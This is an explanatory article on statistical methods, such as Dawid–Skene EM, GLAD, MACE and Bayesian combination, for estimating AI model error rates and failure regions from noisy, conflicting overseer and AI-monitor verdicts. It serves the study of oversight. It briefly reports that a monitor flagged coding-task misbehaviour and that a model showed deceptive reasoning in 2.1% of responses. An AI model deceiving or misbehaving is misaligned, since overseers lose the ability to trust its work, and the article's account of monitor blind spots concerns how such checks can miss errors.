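# Inferring where a model errs from noisy and conflicting overseer signals

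## What does it mean to infer where a model errs?

Inferring where a model errs means working out, from the judgements of imperfect overseers, which parts of an AI model's work are wrong. Overseers may be people, such as paid annotators or ordinary users, or AI systems that a developer runs as judges or monitors. An overseer judges one output or action at a time, and a verdict of "error" is called a flag. Overseers miss errors, flag correct work, contradict one another and see only part of what the model does. Because most of the model's work is correct, they have far more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch a real error. Nobody has a complete record of which work is wrong, so the analyst has to estimate that together with how far to trust each overseer.

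The statistics for this began in medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimated the error rates of individual clinicians from patient records without knowing the true answers. Crowdsourcing, or paying many strangers online to label data, later made the same problem common. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and reward, to look for situations in which an agent errs because its training differed from the real world.

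### An output, a rate or a region

"Where does the model err?" can mean different things, depending on who asks.

A person about to rely on one answer wants to know whether that answer is wrong. This is the goal of truth inference, which *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines as inferring the true answer to each task from the workers' answers.

A company deciding whether to release a new model mostly wants to know the base rate of errors, the share of all cases in which the model is truly wrong. No single case matters much. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with the new model and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had an AI monitor grade the results for misbehaviour. The monitor raised 34 severe flags against the new model and 73 against the old one. If the monitor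 is about equally reliable on both models, that comparison is informative even when some of the flags are false.

A developer who wants to repair a model needs to know what kind of input it gets wrong. A failure region is a set of similar inputs or situations in which the model errs much more often than elsewhere. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. It also wrongly answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both mistakes are consistent with the model treating colder places as further north. Two cases prove very little, but they suggest what inputs to test next, which an overall error rate could not do.

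Researchers have built many tools to search for such regions. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) lists several, including SliceFinder, which looks for combinations of features with high error, and Domino, which works on a neural network's learned representations of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that most of these algorithms start from a collection of known errors. Under real oversight, the analyst has only flags, many of them false, and no record of unflagged errors. Basic truth inference handles unreliable verdicts but does not account for the possibility that neighbouring cases might fail together.

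### What overseers supply

The simplest signal is a label, "correct" or "wrong". A rating gives the judgement on a scale, such as 1 to 10. In a comparison, the overseer picks the better of two outputs, which is often easier than scoring one, but both may be wrong or both right. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) considers these alongside more detailed signals. In a correction, the overseer improves the model's flawed attempt, which gives direct evidence of an error and its location. In a demonstration, the overseer does the task. This is weaker evidence of error, because a model that acts differently from the demonstrator may still be acting acceptably. The paper also includes descriptive feedback, a judgement about a set of features ("situations like these are bad"), which comes closest to identifying a region where the model errs.

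Users also produce a signal without being asked, by complaining. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted complaints from real conversations with chatbots. Some users repeat or rephrase the request, ask for clarification, or point out the mistake, with or without saying how to fix it. A complaint does not always mean that the model made an error. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan has revealed a preference, and the recipe may have been fine for everyone else. An AI model used to sort the complaints classified 47.9% of them as relevant to all users who might ask the same question. A human reviewer accepted 86.1% of a sample of 165 such decisions.

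### Why the signals are hard to read

The most familiar difficulty is noise, since any single verdict may be mistaken. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how often an AI judge's verdicts were right. They planted errors in good answers, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer twice, once with feedback about the error and once without. In 205 cases, only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, so a sound judge should have picked it every time. The judge, a stronger model than the reviser, picked it in 54.6% of those cases.

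When several overseers look at the same case, their verdicts may conflict. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with three workers who judge whether each of the six possible pairs of four product listings describes the same product. The third worker is right on all six, yet a majority vote gets one pair wrong because the two weaker workers outvote the third. Sparsity causes a tie on another pair, which the second worker skipped, leaving one verdict on each side. Redundancy, the number of verdicts collected on each case, is usually low because verdicts cost money, and it is probably zero for most of what a deployed model does.

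The cases that receive verdicts are rarely a random sample, which creates a selection problem. For example, OpenAI tests its models' factual reliability on conversations that users had flagged as containing errors, and warns that error rates there should be far higher than in ordinary use. These conversations are useful for finding errors, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often errors occur in ordinary use.

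These problems are worse when errors are rare. In the replayed coding tasks, the monitor raised 34 severe flags, or 0.063% of cases, while it flagged 13.62% of tasks for minor misbehaviour. Outside synthetic tests, every flag at the monitor's top severity level had been a false positive, so there is no real case from which to estimate how often it would catch misbehaviour that severe.

People sometimes disagree because they value different things, not because one of them has made a mistake. Two people may rank a blunt answer and a gentle one differently for this reason, and then there is no single true label for a statistical model to recover. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI answers, in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement and pure annotation error explained fewer than a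 quarter of those. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a diagnostic of whether a labelling task behaves as if it had one shared truth. The measures below assume that the task does behave this way.

### A running example, and how to score an overseer

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, a base rate of 2%. Three overseers check every output, and each flags 60% of the errors and 3% of the correct outputs. These numbers are invented, but the base rate is plausible. AEI, a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI found deceptive reasoning in 2.1% of the responses of its GPT-5 reasoning model.

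Two of these figures describe an overseer completely when the only verdicts are "error" and "correct". Sensitivity is the probability that the overseer flags an actual error, here 60%. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a correct case, here 3%. (Medical writers prefer specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.) Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate don't depend on how common errors are, and together they determine the overseer's confusion matrix, a table giving the probability of each verdict for each true class.

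A person who reads an overseer's flags will find that most of them are wrong. Each overseer catches 120 of the 200 errors but also flags 294 of the 9,800 correct outputs, so its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is only 29% (120 of 414). If 20% of the outputs were errors instead of 2%, the same overseer's precision would be 83%.

The table sets one overseer against a rule that calls every output correct without looking.

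| Measure | How to compute it | One overseer | "Everything is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, also called recall | flagged errors ÷ all errors | 60% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | flagged correct outputs ÷ all correct outputs | 3% | 0% |
| Precision | flagged errors ÷ all flags | 29% | undefined |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 39% | 0% |
| Accuracy | right verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 96.3% | 98% |
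| Balanced accuracy | mean of sensitivity and specificity | 78.5% | 50% |

The rule that finds nothing has a higher accuracy than the overseer who finds 120 errors. With 9,800 correct outputs, even a low false-alarm rate produces 294 false alarms, which lower the overseer's accuracy more than the 120 catches raise it. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* (Isaksen, Nørregaard and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with an imaginary blind cardiologist who screens heart traces for a condition that 2% of people have. Guessing "ill" at random for 2% of patients gives the cardiologist an accuracy of 96.1%, almost the same as the overseer's, but an F1 of only 2.5%.

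There is less agreement on what to use instead. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for the measure in their title when the purpose is to compare how often different models misbehave. Write s for the overseer's sensitivity, f for the false-alarm rate and x for the true base rate. The share of outputs that the overseer flags is then

y = s·x + f·(1 − x).

If two models' true error rates differ, their flagged shares differ by that gap multiplied by (s − f), where s is the share of errors the overseer flags and f is the share of correct outputs it flags. This multiplier is called Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so the two measures rank overseers identically. In one case, 8.3% of 1,000 examples contained violations. Judge A caught 76% of them with 32% precision, and Judge B caught 57% with 41% precision. Judge B ranks first on accuracy and F1, but Judge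 A does on balanced accuracy. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

That simulation drew the models' violation rates evenly from between 1% and 50%, so errors were not rare in most of the models. The advice is weaker when errors are rare, because false alarms add random variation to the flagged share. At a base rate of 2%, Judge B's lower false-alarm rate would slightly outweigh its smaller J, and B would detect a difference between two models a little more reliably. The multiplier also assumes that a judge is equally strict with every model. Medical writers worry more about the individual patient. Isaksen and colleagues recommend sensitivity, precision and F1, all of which ignore correctly cleared cases. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues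 (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, caution that balanced accuracy can look high for a poor predictor when the condition is rare. The overseer in the running example has a balanced accuracy of 78.5%, even though seven in ten of its flags are wrong. Precision and recall, preferably read together, are better measures for finding errors.

The same overseer also misstates the base rate, since 414 flags in 10,000 outputs suggest that the model errs 4.1% of the time, twice the truth. Rearranging the formula corrects this:

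x = (y − f)/(s − f) = (0.0414 − 0.03)/(0.60 − 0.03) = 0.02.

But the correction requires s and f, and when errors are rare, a small mistake about the overseer's false-alarm rate causes a large mistake in the model's estimated error rate. An analyst who believed the false-alarm rate was 2% instead of 3% would conclude that the model errs 3.7% of the time. One who believed it was 4% would conclude that the model errs 0.25% of the time.

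Finding a region where a model errs can be easier than identifying individual errors. Suppose that all 200 errors fall within one group of 500 similar inputs. An overseer would flag about 26% of that group and 3% of everything else, so the group would stand out even though most flags overall are false. About 93% of the flags inside the group would be correct, while all those outside it would be false. If the 200 errors were scattered evenly, every group of inputs would have a flag rate of about 4%, and there would be no region to find. The three overseers' error rates also don't show whether they miss the same 80 errors or different ones. If they miss the same ones, the second and third overseers catch no errors that the first missed.

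## How can overseers' reliability be estimated without an answer key?

The running example took each overseer's sensitivity and false-alarm rate as given, but in practice an analyst usually has only the verdicts. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) describes the circular problem this creates. Knowing whom to trust would reveal the correct labels, but the only sure way to learn whom to trust is to know the correct labels already.

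Truth inference starts with a rough guess at the truth, scores the overseers against it, uses the scores to improve the guess, and repeats. Zheng and colleagues show this with a product-matching example in which a majority vote gets one of six pairs wrong and ties on another. If the tie breaks the right way, the three workers disagree with the majority's answers 3, 2 and 1 times. A method called PM divides each worker's count by the largest count and uses the negative logarithm as that worker's weight, which gives 0, 0.41 and 1.10. A weighted vote now gets all six pairs right. Further rounds raise the third worker's weight to 16.09 and leave the first worker's near zero, so the final answers depend almost entirely on the third worker. That worker was right about all six pairs, but six pairs are weak evidence for trusting one person so heavily.

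The loop works because accurate overseers tend to give the correct answer, so they agree with one another more often than chance. Agreement on a shared mistake looks the same in the data, so everything in this section depends on overseers making errors independently.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene replaced improvised weights with a probability model of how the verdicts arise. When the only verdicts are "error" and "correct", x is still the base rate, but each overseer j now has its own sensitivity sⱼ and false-alarm rate fⱼ. The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one overseer's verdict gives no information about another's.

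Consider case i. If it is an error, the probability of the verdicts it received is a product, Aᵢ, with a factor sⱼ for each overseer who flagged it and 1 − sⱼ for each who cleared it. If it is correct, the probability is a similar product, Bᵢ, built from fⱼ and 1 − fⱼ. Nobody knows which applies, so the model adds the two possibilities, each weighted by how common it is. Multiplying over all cases gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole set of verdicts:

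L = ∏ᵢ [x·Aᵢ + (1 − x)·Bᵢ].

An overseer who skipped a case contributes no factor to it, so the model copes with sparse verdicts. With more than two classes, each overseer has a full confusion matrix. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write the general likelihood as

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ · ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, vᵢⱼ),

where πₖ is the share of cases in class k, vᵢⱼ is overseer j's verdict on case i, and θⱼ(k, v) is the probability that overseer j gives verdict v when the truth is k.

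The aim is to find the values of x, sⱼ and fⱼ that maximise L. These values can't be solved for directly because L is a product of sums. If the true labels were known, the best estimates could be found by counting. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm uses this fact by alternating between two steps.

The E-step holds the current estimates fixed and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each case is an error:

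mᵢ = x·Aᵢ / [x·Aᵢ + (1 − x)·Bᵢ].

The M-step holds those probabilities fixed and re-estimates the parameters. With known labels, the log-likelihood would contain ln(x·Aᵢ) for each error and ln((1 − x)·Bᵢ) for each correct case. EM includes both terms for every case and weights them by mᵢ and 1 − mᵢ:

Q = Σᵢ [mᵢ·ln(x·Aᵢ) + (1 − mᵢ)·ln((1 − x)·Bᵢ)].

Let vᵢⱼ be 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. The only part of Q that involves sⱼ is Σᵢ mᵢ[vᵢⱼ·ln sⱼ + (1 − vᵢⱼ)·ln(1 − sⱼ)]. Its slope is zero when Σᵢ mᵢvᵢⱼ/sⱼ = Σᵢ mᵢ(1 − vᵢⱼ)/(1 − sⱼ), which rearranges to the first line below. The other two lines follow in the same way, with N the number of cases:

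sⱼ = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢⱼ / Σᵢ mᵢ

fⱼ = Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)vᵢⱼ / Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)

x = Σᵢ mᵢ / N.

The sums for sⱼ and fⱼ cover only the cases that overseer j checked. The formulas are the ordinary definitions of sensitivity, false-alarm rate and base rate, applied to fractional cases. A case with mᵢ = 0.77 counts as 0.77 of an error and 0.23 of a correct output.

A round of EM never lowers the likelihood. Apart from a term that does not depend on the parameters, Q is a lower bound on the log-likelihood and equals it at the current estimates, so raising Q also raises the likelihood. The analyst stops when the estimates barely change. This may happen at a local maximum, where the likelihood is higher than at nearby values but not necessarily the highest overall, so the starting point matters. Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2024), in *Peerannot*, start from a majority vote. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning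 From Crowds*, start from the share of overseers who flagged each case and suggest several restarts as a safeguard. Hovy and colleagues run their model from 100 random starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood.

### What three verdicts imply

Suppose first that the analyst knows the parameters of the running example: a base rate of 2%, a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. The analyst then needs only the E-step, which is easiest to follow in odds. Before anyone checks an output, the odds that it is wrong are 1 to 49. A flag multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.03 = 20, and a clean verdict multiplies them by 0.40/0.97, or about 0.41. One flag and two clean verdicts therefore give odds of 1/49 × 20 × 0.41 × 0.41, or about 0.07, which is a probability of 6.5%.

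The table shows how the 10,000 outputs would divide on average if the three overseers err independently.

| Flags out of three | Errors | Correct outputs | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 8,944 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 58 | 830 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 86 | 26 | 77% |
| 3 | 43 | 0.3 | 99% |

A flag from one overseer, considered alone, is right 29% of the time. If the other two overseers see nothing wrong, the probability of an error falls to 6.5%. If either of them also flags the output, it rises to at least 77%. The base rate matters as much as the votes. If only 0.2% of outputs were errors, two flags out of three would imply an error probability of about 25%.

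The analyst can also choose the probability above which an output counts as an error. A threshold of 50% finds 130 of the 200 errors, with 26 false alarms. An analyst more concerned about missed errors could also inspect the 888 outputs with a single flag, which contain another 58 errors.

When the overseers are equally reliable, as here, the 50% line gives the same answers as a majority vote. The model is useful when their reliability differs. Suppose a careful overseer catches 90% of errors and flags 0.5% of correct outputs, while two careless ones each catch 30% and flag 5%. If only the careful overseer flags an output, it is wrong with probability 67%. If only the two careless overseers flag it, the probability is 7%. In both cases, the model gives the opposite answer to a majority vote. Raykar and colleagues show that the log-odds of an error are a weighted sum of the votes, in which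 each overseer's weight is logit(sⱼ) + logit(1 − fⱼ), where logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)). An overseer who misses most errors can still have a large weight if false alarms are very rare.

Now suppose the analyst doesn't know the parameters, and the verdicts match the averages in the table. A majority vote marks 156 outputs as errors. Each overseer appears to have a sensitivity of 76% when scored against those. This is too high because each overseer's vote helped decide what counted as an error, and the errors that two or three of them missed aren't counted. EM gradually lowers the estimate to 71%, 69% and 68% in the next three rounds, and takes a few dozen rounds to settle at 60%. The estimated base rate dips from 1.6% to 1.5% and then climbs to 2%. Dawid and Skene described EM as a "slow but sure" way to obtain the estimates.

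### One accuracy per overseer

Many users judge only a handful of outputs, which may be too few to estimate two numbers per overseer. The common "one-coin" model simplifies this by giving each overseer a single accuracy qⱼ, the probability of a right verdict whatever the truth is. Zheng and colleagues describe ZenCrowd, a system for matching web data using crowd workers, as an example. Its likelihood has the same form as Dawid and Skene's, with qⱼ for each right verdict, 1 − qⱼ for each wrong one, and a base rate fixed at one half.

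Giving overseer j a single accuracy qⱼ assumes that its sensitivity sⱼ equals its specificity 1 − fⱼ, because qⱼ is then the probability both of flagging an error and of not flagging when there is no error. The overseers in the running example don't fit this assumption, since their sensitivity is 60% and their specificity is 97%.

The running example's overseers are 96.3% accurate, so an analyst who put that figure into a one-coin model would assume they catch 96.3% of errors. A clean verdict would then count as very strong evidence that an output is fine. With the true base rate of 2%, the model would give an output with two flags out of three a 35% chance of being wrong, when the true chance is 77%. An analyst who used a 50% threshold would find only the 43 errors that all three overseers flagged. ZenCrowd fixes the base rate at one half, which happens to lift the two-flag cases above the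 threshold because the two wrong assumptions offset each other.

A fourth overseer who approves everything without looking would be right 98% of the time, so a one-coin model would rank them above the three who check the outputs. Their approval would then cut the apparent chance that a two-flag output is wrong from 35% to about 1%. In the Dawid–Skene model, the same overseer has a sensitivity of zero and a false-alarm rate of zero. Their approval doesn't change the estimate, because they are equally likely to approve errors and correct outputs.

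### Difficult cases

Dawid and Skene treat all errors as equally easy to notice. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, drop that assumption in a model called GLAD, which stands for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties. The idea comes from educational testing, where a student's chance of a right answer depends on both the student and the question. The probability that overseer j judges case i correctly is

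P(right verdict) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αⱼβᵢ)).

Here αⱼ is the overseer's ability, and βᵢ is a positive number that is larger for easier cases. An overseer with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time when β is 2, 88% when it is 1 and 55% when it is 0.1. An overseer with an ability of zero is guessing. One with a negative ability can tell the classes apart but reports them the wrong way round, through malice or a misread instruction, so the model counts that overseer's votes in reverse.

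EM still works, but the M-step has no simple formula, so a computer has to search for the abilities and difficulties that maximize Q by following its slope. The bigger problem is the number of parameters. For the running example, Dawid–Skene has seven, two for each overseer plus the base rate. GLAD has 10,003 because it adds a difficulty for each output, which has to be estimated from only three verdicts. Whitehill and colleagues therefore use priors, which are assumptions about which values are plausible, to keep the estimates reasonable. In their simulations, the starting point hardly affected the result. Over 50 random starts, the share of correct labels had a standard deviation of 0.024 percentage points.

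GLAD has the same limitation as the one-coin model. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* that GLAD makes sensitivity equal to specificity for every overseer on every case. GLAD's formula for the probability of a correct verdict does not include the true label, so that probability is the same whether or not the case is an error.

Difficulty can partly make up the difference. If errors are generally harder to judge than correct outputs, GLAD can give them lower values of β. An overseer with an ability of 1 would have the running example's 60% sensitivity if β were 0.41 for every error, and its 97% specificity if β were 3.48 for every correct output. But when GLAD estimates whether a particular output is wrong, it compares the two possibilities at the same difficulty. The log-odds of an error are then the log-odds set by the base rate, plus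 βᵢ times the difference between the total ability of those who flagged the output and the total ability of those who cleared it. A split vote suggests a hard case and therefore a small βᵢ, which moves the estimate towards the base rate. If errors are rare and the analyst has set a realistic base rate, this moves the estimate towards "correct", even though a subtle error tends to produce a split vote.

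Difficulty also applies to all overseers at once, so it cannot represent a team in which one person rarely flags anything and another flags at the slightest doubt. To address this, Singer and colleagues propose CC-Rasch, which gives each overseer a separate ability, and each case a separate difficulty, for each class.

### Overseers who guess

Some paid annotators click through tasks without reading them. Hovy and colleagues built MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) to detect them. In its model, annotator j either copies the true label for a case, with probability τⱼ, or ignores the case and draws a label from a personal guessing distribution. A spammer who always picks the first option has a τⱼ near zero and a guessing distribution concentrated on that option.

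With two verdicts, let gⱼ be the probability that a guess is a flag. Then

sⱼ = τⱼ + (1 − τⱼ)·gⱼ and fⱼ = (1 − τⱼ)·gⱼ.

Subtracting fⱼ from sⱼ gives τⱼ, so MACE's measure of trustworthiness is Youden's J. An overseer from the running example has a τ of 0.57 and a g of 0.07. In MACE's terms, this overseer judges 57% of outputs perfectly and guesses "correct" 93% of the time on the rest. That is an odd description of an honest reviewer who misses subtle bugs, but it yields the right error rates. Unlike GLAD, MACE can separate sensitivity from specificity.

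The restriction matters when there are more than two classes. In MACE, an annotator's guesses don't depend on the true class, so the model cannot describe a careful person who often mistakes severe errors for minor ones but never for correct work. Hovy and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately, because a model with too many parameters can fit coincidences in the data.

MACE's other simplification, the assumption that all true labels are equally common, is riskier here. With the running example's real error rates and a base rate of one half, a single flag out of three would imply a 77% chance of error instead of 6.5%, and the analyst would wrongly mark 830 correct outputs as errors. Fitting MACE to the verdicts instead would probably distort its other parameters to compensate, which is hardly better if the purpose is to learn how reliable the overseers are.

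### Priors and communities

An overseer who checks 50 outputs at a base rate of 2% will meet about one error. Plain Dawid–Skene would estimate that person's sensitivity at something close to 0% or 100%, depending on one verdict. Raykar and colleagues add a beta prior, which works like a set of imaginary past cases. If the prior stands for c catches and d misses, the M-step becomes

sⱼ = (c + Σᵢ mᵢvᵢⱼ) / (c + d + Σᵢ mᵢ).

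Suppose we add three imaginary catches and two imaginary misses to each overseer's record. An overseer who catches the one real error then gets an estimated sensitivity of 67% (4/6), and one who misses it gets 50% (3/6). This version usually appears in surveys of the field as LFC, after the paper's title.

In *Bayesian Classifier Combination*, Ghahramani and Kim (2003) put priors on all the parameters of the Dawid–Skene model and draw many thousands of plausible parameter sets instead of settling on one. The spread among those sets indicates how uncertain each estimate is. This is useful when errors are rare, because the estimated base rate then depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Ghahramani and Kim used trained classifiers as overseers, not people, and treated the labels of a validation set as known. They report that a variant with no known labels worked less well in early trials, so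 the method may be less reliable without any answer key. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) replaces the random draws with a faster approximation and recommends priors on individual ability when data are sparse.

A prior chosen for general use can mislead when errors are rare. By default, the software of Pullin and colleagues starts as if each user had already judged eight cases per class and got 60% right. With two classes, this implies an expected false-alarm rate of 40%. Thousands of verdicts would outweigh this assumption, but after a user has correctly cleared 20 good outputs and flagged none, their estimated false-alarm rate would still be about 11%, and any later flag from them would count for too little. Ghahramani and Kim use a prior under which the classes are roughly balanced, which is also a poor match for a model that is right 98% of the time.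 An analyst can and should change both settings for such a model.

An analyst can estimate the prior from all the overseers' verdicts instead of guessing it. The hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene that Pullin and colleagues describe assumes that each overseer's error rates come from a distribution shared by the whole group, and it estimates the centre and spread of that distribution from the data. The fewer verdicts an overseer has given, the more the model pulls their estimated error rates toward the group average.

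One average is a poor summary if the group contains distinct types, such as experts, novices and people who approve everything. Community BCC (CBCC) sorts overseers into types. *Communities of workers* states the added assumption that each worker belongs to a single community, whose members all share the same label probabilities. Zheng and colleagues describe a looser form, in which members' confusion matrices are very similar but not identical. Grouping can greatly reduce the number of parameters to estimate. For K classes, Lefort and colleagues count K² confusion-matrix entries for each worker in the original model, and K² entries plus one weight for each cluster in a related method. With 1,000 users and two verdicts, five clusters reduce 4,000 parameters to 25.

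### Using the inputs themselves

None of the models so far looks at what the overseers were judging. Raykar and colleagues' main proposal does, by training a classifier at the same time as it estimates the overseers' reliability. The single base rate x gives way to a separate probability for each case, pᵢ, which a logistic regression predicts from the case's features:

mᵢ = pᵢ·Aᵢ / [pᵢ·Aᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)·Bᵢ].

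The M-step updates the overseers' error rates as before and also retrains the classifier, using the current mᵢ as its targets. Almost any classifier that accepts probabilities as labels can replace the logistic regression. In a simulation with real mammography data, learning everything together gave a better classifier than first estimating the truth from the verdicts and then training on those estimates.

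This is the most useful extension for finding failure regions. It uses verdicts on similar inputs to help interpret each verdict. Suppose again that all 200 errors fall within one group of 500 similar inputs, so the base rate is 40% there and zero elsewhere. If the classifier learns this, one flag out of three inside the group implies a 69% chance of error, compared with 6.5% when the model ignores the inputs. The same flag outside the group implies almost no chance of error.

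The method still assumes that an overseer is equally reliable on every kind of input. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that this is not quite true of radiologists, some of whom are better at detecting certain lesions because of their training. They also acknowledge that radiologists don't err independently, since nearly all of them recognise an advanced cancer. Both problems also arise in AI oversight. If every overseer is weak on one kind of input, they will raise few flags there, and the classifier will learn that the model performs well on those inputs, whether or not it does.

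### Rules and automated detectors

Overseers can be programs as well as people. Whitehill and colleagues point out that GLAD can combine human labellers with automatic classifiers. Weak supervision extends this approach to build training data without labelling each example by hand. Developers write many rough labelling rules, such as "flag any answer that cites a nonexistent function", and also use existing classifiers or prompt an AI judge for labels. A label model then estimates each source's reliability from its agreements and disagreements with the others, and outputs a probability for each case. Weaver applies the same idea to checking model outputs by combining weak AI verifiers.

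Many of these label models closely resemble the one-coin model but let sources abstain. Source j votes on a share cⱼ of cases and is right with probability qⱼ when it votes. If cⱼ is the same for errors and correct outputs, an abstention carries no information about whether an output is wrong, so it can be left out of the calculation.

When a detector can only raise an alarm, its silence is weak evidence that the output is fine. Treating that silence as a neutral abstention discards this evidence. It is safer to treat "no vote" as a third verdict in a Dawid–Skene confusion matrix, with one probability of "no vote" for errors and another for correct outputs.

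The table compares the models for J overseers and N cases with two classes.

| Model | Parameters | Main assumptions | Overseer it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-coin (ZenCrowd) | J | Equal accuracy on both classes; base rate of one half | Generally good or generally poor |
| GLAD | J + N | Equal accuracy on both classes at a given difficulty | Good or poor, and worse on hard cases; may reverse labels |
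| MACE | 2J | Copies the truth or guesses; all labels equally common | Spammer, or someone who favours one verdict |
| Dawid–Skene | 2J + 1 | Fixed error rates; independent mistakes | Any mix of sensitivity and false alarms |
| LFC, BCC | 2J + 1, plus priors | As Dawid–Skene, with assumptions about plausible error rates | The same, including people with few verdicts |
| CBCC | About 2 per community, plus memberships | Overseers fall into a few types | A member of a recognisable type |
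| Raykar's joint model | 2J, plus the classifier's | Features predict errors; reliability is the same on all inputs | As Dawid–Skene |
| Label model with abstention | 2J | Abstaining is unrelated to the truth | A rule or detector that votes on only some cases |

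## When do the verdicts contain enough information?

EM returns error rates even when the verdicts cannot determine them. A statistical model is identifiable if unlimited verdicts would leave only one set of parameters that fits. If a model is not identifiable, collecting more verdicts of the same kind cannot determine its parameters. An analyst with an identifiable model may still have too few verdicts, which is likely when errors are rare.

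### Counting unknowns

Two overseers who each answer "error" or "correct" can produce four patterns of answers on an output. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, so only three are free to vary. The Dawid–Skene model has five unknowns for two overseers: two sensitivities, two false-alarm rates and the base rate. With three overseers, there are seven free frequencies and seven unknowns. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives the general count for R overseers as 2^R − 1 free frequencies and 2R + 1 unknowns. Four overseers give 15 free frequencies for 9 unknowns, and the analyst can use the surplus to test whether the model fits.

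With only two overseers, the gap is large in practice. Suppose two of the overseers in the running example judge an unlimited number of outputs. Both flag 0.81% of them, each flags another 3.33% alone, and both clear the remaining 92.5%. Every row of this table reproduces those figures, even though the table only includes cases where the two are equally reliable.

| Base rate | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Unanimous flags per 10,000 if an identical third overseer joins |
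|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 3.3% | 59 |
| 2% (the truth) | 60% | 3.0% | 43 |
| 5% | 39% | 2.3% | 30 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.15% | 16 |

Any base rate from 0.7% to 21% would fit two overseers' verdicts. Adding a third overseer lets us tell the explanations apart, because each predicts a different number of unanimous flags, as the last column shows.

Some researchers still fit the Dawid–Skene model to two overseers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) fitted it to labels from two language models, using starting values from 400 human-labelled examples and priors that favoured accurate annotators. The starting values and priors supplied information missing from the two models' labels, so the estimated reliabilities depend heavily on them, however many cases the two models label.

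### What the count leaves out

Seven frequencies do not always determine seven unknowns. If the third overseer approves everything, the four patterns in which that person raises a flag never occur, so the analyst has only the information that two overseers would provide.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, set out the full conditions, using a theorem that Kruskal proved in 1977. Sort the overseers into three groups and write a table for each group, with one column of verdict probabilities for each true class. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number k such that any k of its columns are linearly independent. For K classes, the parameters are unique if

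k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2K + 2.

With two classes, the three groups' ranks must add up to 6. A group's rank is 2 if its verdicts differ between errors and correct outputs, and 1 if they don't, so each group must contain someone informative. Both classes must also occur, and the overseers' errors must be independent given the true label. Without independence, the verdicts may support only a range of values. Mattner and Mattner (2012) show this for two laboratory tests in *Confidence Bounds for the Sensitivity Lack of a Less Specific Diagnostic Test*.

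Even then, the verdicts can separate two classes of output without showing which class is the errors. In the running example, the verdicts would be just as likely if 98% of outputs were errors and the overseers flagged 3% of the errors and 60% of the correct outputs. Egami and Shin resolve this ambiguity by assuming that one specified overseer's sensitivity is higher than its false-alarm rate. Other methods assume that most overseers are better than chance. An analyst who is sure that the model is right more than half the time can also resolve it.

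### Two groups with different base rates

Two overseers can be enough if they judge two groups of cases and the model's errors are more common in one group than in the other. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, assume that each test (here, each overseer) has the same error rates in both groups. There are then six unknowns (four error rates and two base rates) and six free frequencies, three from each group.

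They applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that one test missed 3.4% of cases and the other 3.1%. An earlier study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis had found similar rates of 3.0% and 3.3%.

A developer could try the same with two AI monitors and two versions of a model, but the versions may have similar base rates. If the rates are 2% and 3%, a monitor with the running example's error rates flags only 0.57 percentage points more of the second version's outputs than of the first's, and Hui and Walter's formulas divide by that difference. It is also doubtful that each monitor has the same error rates on both versions, as the method assumes, because a better model may make subtler mistakes as well as fewer.

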